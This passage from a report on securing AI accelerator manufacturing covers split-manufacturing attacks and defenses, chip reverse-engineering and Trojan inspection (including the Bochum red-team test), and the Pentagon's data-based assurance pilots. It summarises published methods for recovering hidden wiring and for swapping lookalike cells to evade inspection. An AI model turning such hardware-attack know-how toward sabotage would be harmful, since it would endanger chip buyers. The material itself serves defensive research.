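| Machine learning, 2018 | superblue1 | 847,000 | M4 | 3% |

For c7552 alone the results range from 11% to 94%, so a recovery rate means little unless the split layer and type of layout are also given. The large circuits resisted the attacks much better than the small ones. Even in superblue1, one of the large circuits, a 2016 method produced a list of nearby candidates that contained the right partner 82% of the time. Such lists are not enough on their own to reconstruct a circuit. Patnaik and colleagues calculate that with 500 cut wires and an average of only 1.4 candidates for each, up to 10 to the power of 73 circuits remain possible.

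These results are at least six years old and probably understate what an attacker could do today. Li and colleagues trained on nine layouts, whereas a large foundry has the complete layouts of thousands of chips it makes for other customers. Neural networks have also improved greatly since 2019.

Another family of attacks doesn't rely on proximity. In 2018 Chen and Vemuri replaced the missing wires with switches that could make any connection, then used a logic solver to find settings that matched the behavior of a working chip. They recovered a functionally correct circuit in every case they tried, including the b18 benchmark. The attacker needs a finished chip for comparison. Military chips are hard to buy, as Perez and Pagliarini point out, but AI accelerators are much easier to get.

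### Defenses and their price

Rajendran and colleagues proposed the first defense themselves, swapping the positions of some of the blocks' pins so that the nearest candidate would be wrong. After 49 swaps in c7552, the attack still restored 91% of the connections, down from 94%.

A more thorough approach is to break the link between distance and connection. Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Split Manufacturing*, measured that link with a quantity from information theory, the mutual information:

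I(X; D) = H(X) − H(X | D)

X is 1 if two gates are connected and 0 if they aren't, and D is the distance between them. H(X) is the attacker's uncertainty about the connection before measuring the distance, and H(X | D) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the mutual information I is zero, the attacker learns nothing about the connection from the distance. The researchers shuffled the gates of c7552 in steps of 10% and found that the attack's success fell roughly in line with the mutual information.

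Shuffling every gate gave the best protection, but the overhead could reach 600%. The lower-overhead methods group gates so that connected ones tend to end up in different areas of the chip. These cut the attack's success by a factor of 5.3 on average for a split at M1, but only 1.7 at M3, where the visible wires start to reveal which gates are connected.

Designers can also force wires up above the cut, a technique called wire lifting. This hides a wire's route but leaves its two gates where they were, so an attacker can still infer the connection from their proximity. Patnaik and colleagues addressed this by swapping the destinations of randomly chosen wires, letting the layout software place and route the false circuit, and restoring the correct connections in the upper layers. In superblue1, the average distance between gates with swapped connections rose from 14 to 198 microns. The network-flow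 attack recovered none of the swapped connections in the small ISCAS circuits. Power rose by 11.5% and delay by 10% in those circuits, but by only 3.5% and 2.7% in the large superblue designs.

That defense is unproven. Patnaik and colleagues acknowledge that a skilled attacker might recognize signal paths that no sensible engineer would have designed, and they leave the question open.

Sengupta, Nabeel and colleagues (2019), in *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing*, tried to give the method a firmer security basis by locking the front end with a key. They add gates that make the circuit work correctly only if 128 inputs have the right values. Small cells that output a constant 0 or 1 supply those values, and the software places the cells at random. The wires from the cells to the locking gates exist only in the upper layers, so the first foundry can see the cells and the gates but not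 which constant goes where. It also lacks the usual hints, because the distances are random, no wire stubs point toward a connection, and constants have no timing or load limits to exploit. The attacker has to guess each bit, with a 1 in 2^128 chance of getting them all right.

In tests, the network-flow attack got 51% of the key bits right after a split at M4 and 54% at M6, about the same as random guessing. The researchers then gave the attacker all the ordinary connections and tried a million random keys, and every resulting circuit made errors. Compared with unprotected layouts, power rose by 20% for the M4 split and 15% for M6, and delay rose by about 6% for both. The chips were 9% to 10% smaller because the method replaces some logic with a more compact correction circuit.

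The scheme is "formally secure" only in a narrow sense. The proof covers attackers who use the five kinds of hint in Wang and colleagues' method, and the researchers say only that they believe the scheme would withstand others. The proof assumes that the trusted factory keeps the key, that the users are trustworthy, that the attacker has no working chip, and that the attacker wants to recover the whole circuit. A saboteur may need to find only one useful gate, or may just want to make transistors that wear out early, which requires no knowledge of the wiring.

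Sabotage is even easier to plan if the attacker has stolen the full list of gates and connections from the design company. The attacker then only has to work out which physical gate corresponds to which entry in the list. Imeson and colleagues addressed this case in 2013 with k-security, which requires each gate to be indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. With k = 48, a saboteur who wanted to alter one particular gate would have at least 48 equally good candidates. Reaching that level in c432, a circuit of a few hundred gates at most, took 477% more wire. Perez and Pagliarini think that an attacker with the full list defeats the purpose of split manufacturing, but it seems fair to assume that a top-tier state that has spent years breaking into chip designers' networks would have the list.

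*Testing integrated circuits during split fabrication*, a patent document, describes adding a set of upper wires to a few of the front ends solely for testing, which may be a cheaper way to look for sabotage before the wafers are finished. The trusted factory can then measure the untrusted foundry's transistors under conditions the foundry didn't know about. This would probably catch poor workmanship and crude tampering, but only in the samples tested.

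### What splitting would mean for an AI accelerator

An accelerator's size would help hide its wiring. The attacks did worst on the biggest circuits, which had up to about a million gates, whereas a leading accelerator has tens of billions of transistors on each compute die.

But much of that size is repetition. Nvidia's H100 has 132 active copies of its main processing block, and the company publishes diagrams of what each copy contains. Perez and Pagliarini suggest that an attacker who reconstructs one copy of a repeated block may be able to fill in the others after a quick look. On-chip memory is also easy to recognize. Carnegie Mellon's team showed that pattern-matching software could identify the small standard cells in a memory block. The block's regular structure then reveals most of the missing wires. The team's own memory design avoided this, but an accelerator's designers would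 have to redesign every memory on the die in a similar way.

The design would also stop being secret soon after launch. A finished accelerator contains both halves of the design, and anyone who buys one can strip it down layer by layer. NDIA's working group heard in 2017 that specialists could reconstruct a 14 nm design from one to five samples. Accelerators usually stay in production for a year or more, so a hostile state could buy one from an early batch, work out the upper wiring, and have the foundry alter later wafers. A custom military chip that never leaves government custody doesn't have this problem.

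The manufacturing obstacles look harder still. Chipmakers usually form a wire and the vertical connection beneath it, called a via, in a single step, so the first foundry has to stop after a complete metal layer. The trusted factory's vias must then land on the other company's wires. Perez and Pagliarini give a basic condition for this:

M ≥ V + 2E

M is the minimum width of the untrusted foundry's top wires, V is the width of the trusted factory's via, and E is the margin of metal the via needs on each side. If a factory's smallest via is 60 nanometers wide and needs a margin of 10 nanometers on each side, it can land only on wires at least 80 nanometers wide. The lowest wires in leading-edge chips are far narrower. Modern processes add many more rules about the shapes of vias and the ends of wires, so two foundries that meet this condition may still be incompatible.

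An older factory could therefore take over only in the upper layers, where the wires are wide enough. But that leaves far more of the circuit visible, and the attacks on small circuits did much better when the split was at M3 than at M1. Splitting lower would require a trusted factory with almost the same equipment as TSMC. If the United States had one, it would make more sense to build the whole chip there.

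A low split would also cut through design blocks. Memories typically use four or five metal layers and ordinary logic cells about two, so a split at M1 would require redesigning both. Perez and Pagliarini don't expect vendors of ready-made layouts to offer versions for two foundries soon. TSMC has little reason to agree to such a split, because it would have to give another chipmaker half-finished wafers and confidential process data, then argue with it over who was responsible for defective wafers.

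Recent proposals mostly avoid these problems by splitting between dies instead of within one. *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (2025) describes sending the layers of a stacked chip to different foundries and having a trusted foundry assemble them. It also says that the older method works well in most scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with NDIA's verdict or Sandia's wafers. *SAFE-SiP* (2025) more accurately warns that the need for trusted wiring factories limits the scale of split manufacturing and that alignment may reduce yield.

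NDIA's working group had already preferred this kind of division in 2017. It called the approach functional disaggregation: designers put the sensitive part of a chip on a separate die, have a Trusted foundry make that die, and buy the rest commercially. NDIA expected the approach to suit many programs, but warned that the commercial dies could still contain Trojans and that the newly exposed connections might reduce performance and security.

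Accelerators already consist of several dies on an interposer, so different factories can make the dies and the interposer. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) proposes having a trusted factory make the interposer, so that the foundries making the dies never learn how the whole system connects. An interposer needs much coarser wiring than a processor, and chipmakers don't have to ship unfinished processor wafers to one another. For an accelerator, however, hiding the interposer's wiring would conceal little, because most of the wires connect the compute dies to one another or to high-bandwidth memory, which follows a public standard. A single foundry would also still make the compute die and have its complete layout.

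*Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) describes a second version, which uses active interposers. These contain transistors as well as wires, and a trusted American factory could make them on an older process. The dies on top would have to communicate through circuits in the interposer, so none could impersonate another, and monitors could check for other kinds of attack while the system runs. This is more relevant to protecting model weights than hiding the layout is, because it limits what a compromised die can do.

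The difficulty is speed, because a B200 moves about 8 terabytes a second between its compute dies and its memory, and circuits made on an older process would have to carry and check that traffic without slowing it down. The interposer also can't stop a Trojan that works entirely within the compute die, for instance by weakening the random numbers used to generate an encryption key.

Locking might also move to the package. Sengupta and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a trusted packaging house could replace the trusted wiring factory by connecting the 128 key inputs to fixed values in the package. This would add little to a package that already has thousands of connections. But their proof assumes that the attacker has no working chip, which is no longer true once accelerators are on sale.

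## Inspecting finished chips for tampering

Inspection does not require a trusted factory, whereas accreditation and split manufacturing each require at least one. The buyer examines what is physically in a finished chip and compares it with the design sent to the factory. In principle this works for chips from any country and any process, including the leading-edge processes that no Trusted supplier offers. It protects only the chip's integrity, and it cannot detect a Trojan that was already in the design files, because the chip would match them.

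DARPA tried to make inspection measurable through a program on trust in integrated circuits. According to *TRUST*, the agency's summary of the program, DARPA judged methods by the probability of detecting a changed chip and the probability of rejecting a good one. The second measure is necessary because a method could catch every Trojan by rejecting every chip. DARPA counted any change as something to detect, so inspectors didn't have to guess what a Trojan would look like. Over three one-year phases, contractors had to examine more transistors in less time while making fewer errors of both kinds. For a DARPA project on chip trust, a "black hat" team at the USC Information Sciences Institute built benchmark Trojans and analyzed what the "white hat" inspectors could do. DARPA's summary gives neither numerical targets nor scores, so the best public evidence on detection rates comes from university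 researchers.

### Taking a chip apart

The most detailed way to see a chip's structure destroys it. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, describe the process roughly as follows:

1. Remove the package. Acid dissolves most plastic packages, while a package with several dies under a metal lid may need milling.
2. Cut through one chip to measure the thickness and material of each layer. This uses up a sample before the real work starts.
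3. Strip the layers one at a time with chemicals, abrasives or beams of ions, keeping the surface flat and stopping before the next layer is damaged.
4. Photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope. The microscope sees only a small area at once, so it takes a grid of overlapping pictures.
5. Stitch the pictures into one large image per layer, then line up the layers.
6. Use software to recognize the wires, the vias between layers, and the transistors or logic cells.
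7. Trace the connections to recover the netlist.

An inspector who has the original layout can skip the last step and instead check whether each part of the image matches the file. The earlier steps still have to go well, because dust hides parts of the circuit, uneven etching leaves residue or eats into the layer below, and a mistake in one step carries over into the next. Karadağ and colleagues write that perfect results require several samples of the same chip.

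### Forty planted changes

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, presented an unusually open test of this method in 2023. The team had the design files for four chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm, because Thorben Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research. Nobody can add a Trojan to finished silicon, so Moos changed the design files instead, and the untouched chips then differed from the files as if a factory had tampered with them (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*).

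He made ten changes per chip at random positions. In four of these changes, the chip had a logic cell where the file showed only filler, which occupies empty space. In the other six, the chip's logic cell differed from the one in the file. The 40 changes affected about 0.001% of the 3.4 million cells, and the blue team didn't know what they were or where.

The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until the cells showed, so it only needed to image the bottommost layer. Stitching errors had distorted the combined image into a slight trapezoid, so the software stretched it to fit the design's coordinates before cutting out a picture of every cell. The software found added cells by looking for vias in places that should have held filler, and replaced cells by comparing each picture with a reference picture of a cell with the same label.

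| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms, added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms, replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
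| Software time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms. A person can check 517 pictures in an afternoon, so the false alarms were tolerable on chips this small. The three misses are more worrying because they all came from the newest process, where the team found only three of six replaced cells. Six cells are too few to give a firm detection rate, and the result is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

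The test was also easier than detecting a real attack in one respect, because Moos placed his changes at random, while a saboteur would choose changes that are hard to see. An image of the bottommost layer doesn't show wires rerouted higher up, so checking for those requires stripping and imaging the wiring layers too.

### Changes that don't show

Puschner and colleagues hoped that sharper images or better software would catch the changes they had missed. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) tested this on the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They averaged up to 50 copies of each type of cell to remove noise, recorded where the vias were, and compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions. They scored each pair by the share of vias that matched, so a score of 1 means that the two cells have identical via patterns.

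Most pairs were easy to tell apart, but five pairs in the 28 nm library and one each in the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had a score of 1. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older processes and 0.50 for 28 nm. Better images of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish two cells whose vias are in the same places, so the cell libraries are part of the problem. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse at smaller nodes, which is plausible, but they had only one 28 nm library and nothing newer.

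In the original test, their software found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the 2023 software had missed. It raised 30 false alarms at 90 nm, 16 at 40 nm and 91 at 28 nm, but more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where it misidentified bright specks in the images as vias. It did worse when the researchers simulated swaps between the most similar cells. At 65 nm it missed about half the swaps for two of the ten most similar pairs, and for the identical pairs at other nodes it did little better than chance. In a design exercise that did not involve making a chip, a handful of swaps between lookalike cells defeated a security check in a small processor.

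Changes to the impurities in the silicon are also hard to see in ordinary electron-microscope images, as are adjustments to the manufacturing process that leave the layout alone. Dorschel and colleagues left both out of their study. Special imaging can reveal some differences in impurities, but the researchers expect it to be costly and difficult across a whole die.

Designers can avoid using lookalike cells, so that a substituted cell can't pass for the original. Excluding nine types of cell from a 28 nm design increased its area by only 0.013%, its delay by 0.047% and its power by 0.022%. This has to be done before tape-out, so the buyer of an off-the-shelf accelerator would have to persuade the vendor to do it.

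Public research lags behind current chips. Karadağ and colleagues found 40 papers on reverse engineering chips that stated the process node, and only four of those dealt with 22 nm or below. Chipmakers have used three-dimensional transistors called FinFETs since around 2012, but Karadağ and colleagues found no sign of an established academic ability to reverse engineer them. They could also reproduce key findings from only seven papers, which raises doubts about the older results. Commercial and government laboratories are probably well ahead of universities, judging by what NDIA's working group heard about 14 nm designs. But recovering a design leaves more room for error than proving that none of its billions of transistors is wrong.

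### Looking inside without destroying the chip

DARPA's next program, Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits, started in 2010. According to DARPA's *IRIS*, the program aimed to work out a chip's function without destroying it, even when the buyer has only limited specifications, and to use tests on a few samples to predict how long chips will last. The first aim suits off-the-shelf parts, whose buyers rarely have the layout. USC Viterbi's *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011) reported that researchers would supply about ten test designs over three years to challenge the contractors.

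DARPA (2014) announced that the research institute SRI International had given the Navy's laboratory in Crane, Indiana, a microscope that scans a chip with a narrow infrared laser beam. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so the beam can reach the transistors through the back of the chip and reveal some of what they do. But infrared wavelengths are much longer than the features of a modern chip, which blurs the fine detail.

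Despite these programs, nobody had yet found a definitive way to trust chips from an untrusted factory, according to *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop. Several speakers thought the alternatives to a trusted supplier might give less confidence.

IARPA concentrated on speed and resolution. Its Circuit Analysis Tools program funded equipment for examining circuits at about 22 nm and below. A later program, Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics (RAVEN), aimed to image every layer of a 10 nm chip over one square centimeter in less than 25 days. Published X-ray work is still far slower than that.

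X-ray tomography combines views from many angles into a three-dimensional picture. The sharpest pictures come from synchrotrons, ring-shaped research machines that produce extremely intense X-rays. *New X-ray world record*, from Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute, describes a resolution of 4 nanometers, which the institute and its partners achieved in 2024. That might be fine enough for leading-edge chips, but the sample was a speck less than 5 microns across, taken from a commercial chip. Pictures of larger samples have been coarser. In *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023), researchers combined 2,000 scans of a 16 nm chip into an image with picture elements 27 nanometers wide. Some details remained ambiguous because the X-rays couldn't reach the sample from every angle.

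Synchrotrons are slow for this purpose too. Batey, Rau and Cipiccia (2022), in *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*, scanned a cube 20 microns on a side in just under three hours. A square centimeter of chip contains 250,000 squares of that width, so scanning them all at three hours each would take about 85 years, compared with RAVEN's target of 25 days.

Governments would also prefer not to take sensitive chips to a shared research facility. Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues (2022) point out in *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits using a Scanning Electron Microscope* that most laboratory instruments with good resolution destroy everything outside a tiny region, a serious limitation when the inspector doesn't know where the tampering is. Their team, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Sandia, built an instrument that keeps the rest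 of the chip in place. It fires an electron beam at a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip to produce X-rays a few microns from the wiring.

*A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* (Levine, Alpert and colleagues, 2023) compares part of a 130 nm chip with its design file, structure by structure. Collecting the data for 100 square microns took 20 days. The circuit matched, but the most prominent features in the images were small squares of metal that weren't in the file. They were harmless filler, which the foundry adds to keep each layer flat. DARPA's rule of treating every change as suspicious would therefore produce many false alarms unless the foundry also supplied its final mask data. If it did, the inspector would be relying on a file from the company under suspicion.

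A better detector has since made the instrument much faster. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) imaged about 1,200 cubic microns of the same chip in just over ten hours, at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometers, and found that two hours of data would have been enough. The chip can't be used afterward, because the team had to thin it to six circuit layers and less than 9 microns of silicon. Even at the two-hour rate, a die of 800 square millimeters would take about 500 years. Levine and colleagues note that the number of X-ray photons needed for a given volume rises with the inverse fourth power of the resolution, so going from 80 nanometers to 10 would take about 4,100 (8⁴) times as many.

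Electrical tests are the only ones here that a buyer could realistically run on every chip. Functional tests check the outputs, while side-channel tests compare measurements such as power use and electromagnetic emissions with those from a known good chip or a simulation. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both routinely because they are cheap and leave the chip intact, but say they give limited assurance against a Trojan with a rare trigger. Small Trojans are also hard to detect. A Trojan of 1,000 transistors in a die with 100 billion would account for one part in 100 million, and ordinary differences between chips are far larger than that.

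### How many chips to inspect

Since detailed inspection destroys the chip, a buyer can examine only a sample. Suppose that a fraction f of the chips is altered and that inspection always recognizes an altered one. The probability that n randomly chosen chips all turn out to be clean is

(1 − f)ⁿ

For 95% confidence of catching at least one altered chip, this has to be no more than 0.05, which gives

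n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 / f

If 10% of the chips are altered, inspecting 29 randomly chosen chips gives a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. The number rises to 299 if 1% are altered and to 2,995 if 0.1% are. In an order of 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, the buyer would have to destroy about $90 million worth of hardware in the 0.1% case.

Imperfect inspection increases the sample size needed. If inspection detects an altered chip with probability d, f in the formula becomes f × d, so a 50% detection rate doubles the sample to about 6,000. This assumes that the chance of detection is independent for each altered chip. If the saboteur has swapped in a cell that looks identical to the original, every inspection will miss it, and a larger sample won't help.

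A changed mask is much easier to catch by inspection because it affects every chip made with it. Inspecting one chip is enough if the inspection can recognize the change. An 800-square-millimeter die fills nearly a whole lithography exposure, so each exposure makes a single die and every die carries the alteration. A product made in large numbers may need several sets of masks, and the buyer would have to sample chips from each. A saboteur who wants to alter only a few chips has to treat some wafers differently, which may leave traces in the factory's production data.

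How much a rare alteration matters depends on how the chips are used. If one missile in a thousand has a bad chip, the other 999 still work. A single altered accelerator in a data center matters more if it can leak a key that protects the model's weights. To have a 95% chance of finding one altered chip among 100,000, the buyer would have to inspect 95,000 of them, destroying each one in the process.

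### An 800-square-millimeter die

The 28 nm chip in the 2023 experiment covered 0.962 square millimeters and took 36 hours to image. At that rate, one layer of an 800-square-millimeter die would take one microscope about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years of continuous work. Leading-edge chips have smaller features that need smaller pixels, and halving the pixel width quadruples the number of pixels. They also have more than a dozen wiring layers, although the upper ones are coarse and would be faster to image.

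Specialized equipment would help a great deal. The Bochum researchers noted that some electron microscopes are designed specifically for imaging chips. If such a machine were 100 times as fast as theirs, it would image a single layer in about 12 days. RAVEN's target works out to 200 days for all the layers of one die. That might be acceptable for checking a few dies from each set of masks, particularly if the buyer holds the accelerators back until the results arrive. At the same rate, a sample of 3,000 dies would take more than 1,600 years of machine time.

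The number of false alarms also grows with area. The 2023 software raised 360 on the 28 nm chip, which would become about 300,000 on a die of 800 square millimeters. A person spending ten seconds on each would need more than 800 hours to review them. Better software could reduce this work considerably, and machine learning should help most here. But software took only four of the 40 hours that the 28 nm chip required, so faster analysis wouldn't remove the main delay.

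The compute dies are also only two of the 74 dies in a B200, and the inspector would have to take apart each memory stack before imaging the dies inside. The inspector needs a trustworthy layout of each kind of die for comparison, and a frontier developer that buys finished accelerators doesn't normally have these. It would have to get them from Nvidia and the memory makers, or rely on those companies to do the inspections.

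## Judging chips by design and production data

Detailed inspection destroys the chip and could take years for one large die, so a buyer can check only a few. But design software and factory machines already log much of what happens to every chip. In 2020 the Pentagon began moving toward judging chips by these records, under the slogan "zero trust". The term comes from network security, where it means that even a computer inside the building has to prove its identity. For chips, it means that no factory, employee or design tool is assumed safe just because it has a clearance or an accreditation. The method of collecting and weighing the evidence became known as quantifiable assurance.

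The main reason for the change was access to better factories. Coleman (2023), in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*, presented the findings of a panel of 27 experts that she led as the Air Force's chief scientist. The panel concluded that only the commercial supply chain could meet the department's needs, and that the older controls, which depend on people with security clearances, don't fit leading-edge factories, where software runs and records the process. The panel expected data checks to add little at older plants without much automation, because those plants already depend on people.

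The Senate Armed Services Committee, which ordered the review in 2022, liked the idea, which would let commercial factories make export-controlled chips in large numbers without classified facilities or cleared staff. The committee also noted that chip companies already use such data to make millions of chips a day with very few defects. This is limited evidence that the data would reveal sabotage, because quality control is designed to catch accidents, which tend to lower the yield or shift a measurement. A competent saboteur would try to avoid both effects.

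The department was more cautious. It told its inspector general that it couldn't plan a transition until someone had proved that the new method protects chips at least as well as the Trusted Foundry. The committee worried that this standard was impossible to meet. That worry was reasonable, because nobody has measured how well the Trusted Foundry protects chips, and without that measurement there is no baseline for comparison.

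Even people building the new system doubted that it could remove trust altogether. Serge Leef ran the secure microelectronics business at Microsoft, the lead contractor for the Pentagon's main pilot project. In *Managing Security Trade-offs Against Economics of Chip Design*, Leef (2022) called zero trust "a great aspirational goal" and warned that security has to be traded against speed, silicon area and power.

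### The military GPS chip

The method grew out of one program's attempt to get around the rules. An enemy can easily jam GPS signals or send false ones. The military's newer M-Code signal is more powerful and encrypted, and the Pentagon wanted a small, low-power receiver card for it with a new custom chip. No Trusted supplier had a process good enough for the chip, nor did any factory that complied with the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control exports of military technology. According to Coleman, the program and its vendors found no workable way to change the design or loosen the requirements.

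Instruction 5200.44 required an accredited supplier, and the Pentagon's acquisition office refused to waive the requirement. The program then wrote an analysis of how it could use a commercial process and still protect the chip, and consulted the Joint Federated Assurance Center, DARPA and Sandia about it. The head of acquisition approved the plan and cited it as a pilot for the rest of the department. More than 80% of the plan overlaps with the department's later draft guidance for the lowest level of assurance.

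To get past the export rules, the program kept the military features out of the manufactured chip. They are added later, when the chip is configured, so no one at the factory sees them. The program worked with other officials on a clarification of the rules, which the government published in 2019, and the State Department ruled that the chips were not ITAR items as manufactured. The program could ask companies for bids in December 2019, after spending more than two years getting permission to use a commercial factory.

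AI accelerators already work similarly, since nobody loads the model weights until long after the chip leaves the factory. This keeps the secret from the factory but makes the configuration step more important, and it doesn't stop the factory from adding a Trojan that leaks the secret later.

The program also couldn't get complete design data, a problem that has troubled quantifiable assurance ever since. It required its vendors to hand over all design information and share it with the Joint Federated Assurance Center, but the vendors had licensed some design blocks from other companies under terms that prevented them from passing the blocks on. The design databases therefore arrived with critical pieces missing, and the government couldn't rebuild the design to check it independently.

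Coleman's panel took the case as proof that commercial foundries can meet the department's requirements. That was premature, because the chip was still in design and verification in August 2023. The program had shown that the Pentagon would permit a commercial foundry, an achievement after two years of argument, but it had no finished chip on which to test the security plan.

### What the records can reveal

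Quantifiable assurance relies on comparing what happened with what should have happened. Coleman gives several examples of useful checks, and the table adds a few that follow from how factories keep records.

| Step | Record | Possible sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Design blocks | List of purchased blocks and their test results | A block in the layout that isn't on the list, or that nobody has checked |
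| Layout | Output of the layout software | Gates or wires that aren't in the netlist |
| Mask-making | Inspection results and mask locations | A shape that isn't in the layout, or a mask that left its normal route |
| Wafer fabrication | Arrival and departure times at each machine | A delay in which someone could have tampered with the wafers |
| Wafer fabrication | Machine settings and measurements | One batch treated differently from the others |
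| Wafer fabrication | Numbers of wafers started, scrapped and shipped | Extra chips made for someone else |
| Wafer test | Speed and power use of each die | A group of dies that differs from the rest |

Suppose the wafers for the radar chip normally wait six hours between two machines, and one batch waits 40. The reviewer asks the factory why. If a machine broke down, its maintenance log should show the repair, and other customers' wafers should have waited too. If only the radar wafers were late and nobody can explain it, the reviewer might send a chip from that batch to a laboratory for imaging. Physical inspection is slow, so choosing chips this way makes better use of it than picking them at random.

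Flagging unusual waiting times would produce many false alarms. A leading-edge wafer goes through roughly 1,000 steps. If waiting times followed a normal distribution and reviewers flagged everything more than three standard deviations above the average, chance alone would produce about 1.35 flags per batch. An order of 100,000 B200-type accelerators needs 200,000 compute dies. At 40 good dies per wafer and 25 wafers per batch, that makes 200 batches and about 270 false flags. Real delays are less regular, so there would be more false flags than this, but a small team could still review them. Imaging even a small sample of the same dies would take far longer.

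Some checks also help with confidentiality. Wafer counts can reveal extra copies of a chip but not whether someone copied the layout file, so the panel saw the method mainly as a test of integrity and availability.

The design team and the foundry supply the records, and the government or its contractors review them. In the Pentagon's pilot, the research institute Battelle acted as a red team within the project, looking for weaknesses as an attacker would, and MITRE did the same from outside it. The Joint Federated Assurance Center is responsible for identifying the risks that remain. The program office then decides whether to accept those risks, so its approval does not certify that the chip is uncompromised.

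### The RAMP pilot

The Pentagon tried the method in Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes (RAMP), with Microsoft as the lead contractor. Coleman calls RAMP the department's most significant investment in quantifiable assurance. Microsoft put the design tools in a commercial cloud approved for sensitive but unclassified information, so defense contractors could design chips there and reviewers could receive the data through the same system. The tools came from companies including Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens.

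BAE designed two chips, a microprocessor for use in space and a mixed-signal chip, which combines digital and analog circuits. Raytheon designed a third, a digital transceiver in the form of a chiplet, a small die that designers can combine with others in one package. Two of the designs used Intel 16, Intel's 16 nm-class process, and one used GlobalFoundries' 12LP. Design began in November 2021, tape-out followed in December 2022, and the factories finished the wafers in May 2023.

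The RAMP pilot covered design and fabrication but not packaging, and it aimed only for Level of Assurance 1 (LoA1), the lowest of the department's three levels. It was partly meant to find faults in a draft standard for custom chips. None of the designs used a leading-edge process, and GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process gained Trusted accreditation during the pilot. RAMP therefore tested the draft standard on factories that were easier to access than the ones the department most needed.

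It did show that companies already recorded every data item in the draft standard, except country of origin, during design or manufacture. Both design teams and both foundries delivered what the government requested. Most of the extra work came from doing this for the first time, and the panel expected later designs to need less.

Reviewers found inconsistencies, gaps and previously undetected vulnerabilities in the design data. Coleman's slides don't identify the vulnerabilities, indicate whether they were deliberate, or include a detection rate. The Bochum researchers could calculate a detection rate because they had planted the changes themselves. Without a similar test, reviewers of RAMP's data can't tell how many suspicious things they missed.

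The evidence on fabrication was even more limited. When the panel reported in August 2023, the reviewers had nearly finished with the design data but were still working on the factory data.

Much of the reviewing was tedious because companies reported a daunting amount of data by hand and in different formats. Reviewers looked at each requirement separately, although the panel thought comparing records would reveal more. For example, a reviewer could check the list of purchased design blocks against the chip's floorplan, which shows what sits where. Such comparisons are very hard to do by hand across a whole chip, and the panel suggested using machine learning for some of the work. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, so this is probably now the easiest part of the method to fix.

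More automation won't remove the restrictions on who may see the data. Licenses for some design blocks allowed access only to people whom the reviewers had named individually. Some makers of design software required nondisclosure agreements before anyone could see their tools' output, even though checking a design depends on it. The panel called data sharing a major barrier and doubted that the pilot's arrangements would work on a larger scale.

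Even a reviewer with full access may find no security evidence to review for a design block. Oberg (2024), in *How greater transparency from IP Vendors can enhance national security*, complained that vendors often supply their blocks without any. Oberg has an interest in saying this because he co-founded Cycuity, which sells tools for finding such evidence and took part in RAMP. But the pilot's results support his claim, since checking purchased blocks for security was one of the few tasks that went beyond normal commercial practice.

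The panel also complained about resources. The pilot programs had the equivalent of about four full-time staff, and government employees made up less than one of those four positions. The panel couldn't tell from the department's figures how much it was spending in total on quantifiable assurance.

### What the 2023 review concluded

Coleman's panel objected to the method's name. It wrote that assurance "cannot be measured or quantified", although people can evaluate it using evidence and analysis. A factory can measure the width of a wire, but not the chance that a spy has altered the chip. RAMP didn't estimate how likely or harmful each threat was, and treated them all as equal.

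This undercuts the department's demand for proof that the new method is at least as good as the old one. It also leaves the question of the nuclear missile and the truck radio unresolved, since a program manager can't get a number from either method. The panel instead offered an assurance case, a written argument that states a claim about the chip, the evidence for it and the assumptions behind it, so a reader can at least see which assumptions to challenge.

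The panel also thought the department had set up a false choice between the two approaches. The Trusted Foundry relies on trust in people, while quantifiable assurance relies on trust in data. The Trusted Foundry is better at keeping secrets, but it assumes that cleared workers haven't sabotaged the chip. Data checks can test that assumption, but they can't satisfy laws that limit who may see a classified design. The most sensitive programs would need both.

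To combine them, the panel proposed overlays, which are sets of extra steps added to an ordinary commercial process. A program could choose an overlay for integrity and add another for export-controlled or classified work. At the strictest level of integrity in the panel's sketch, outside experts would check the design before fabrication, and the Joint Federated Assurance Center would physically examine the finished device. Suppliers could decide which overlays to sell, and the panel hoped to find suppliers in Europe, Japan and Taiwan as well as the United States.

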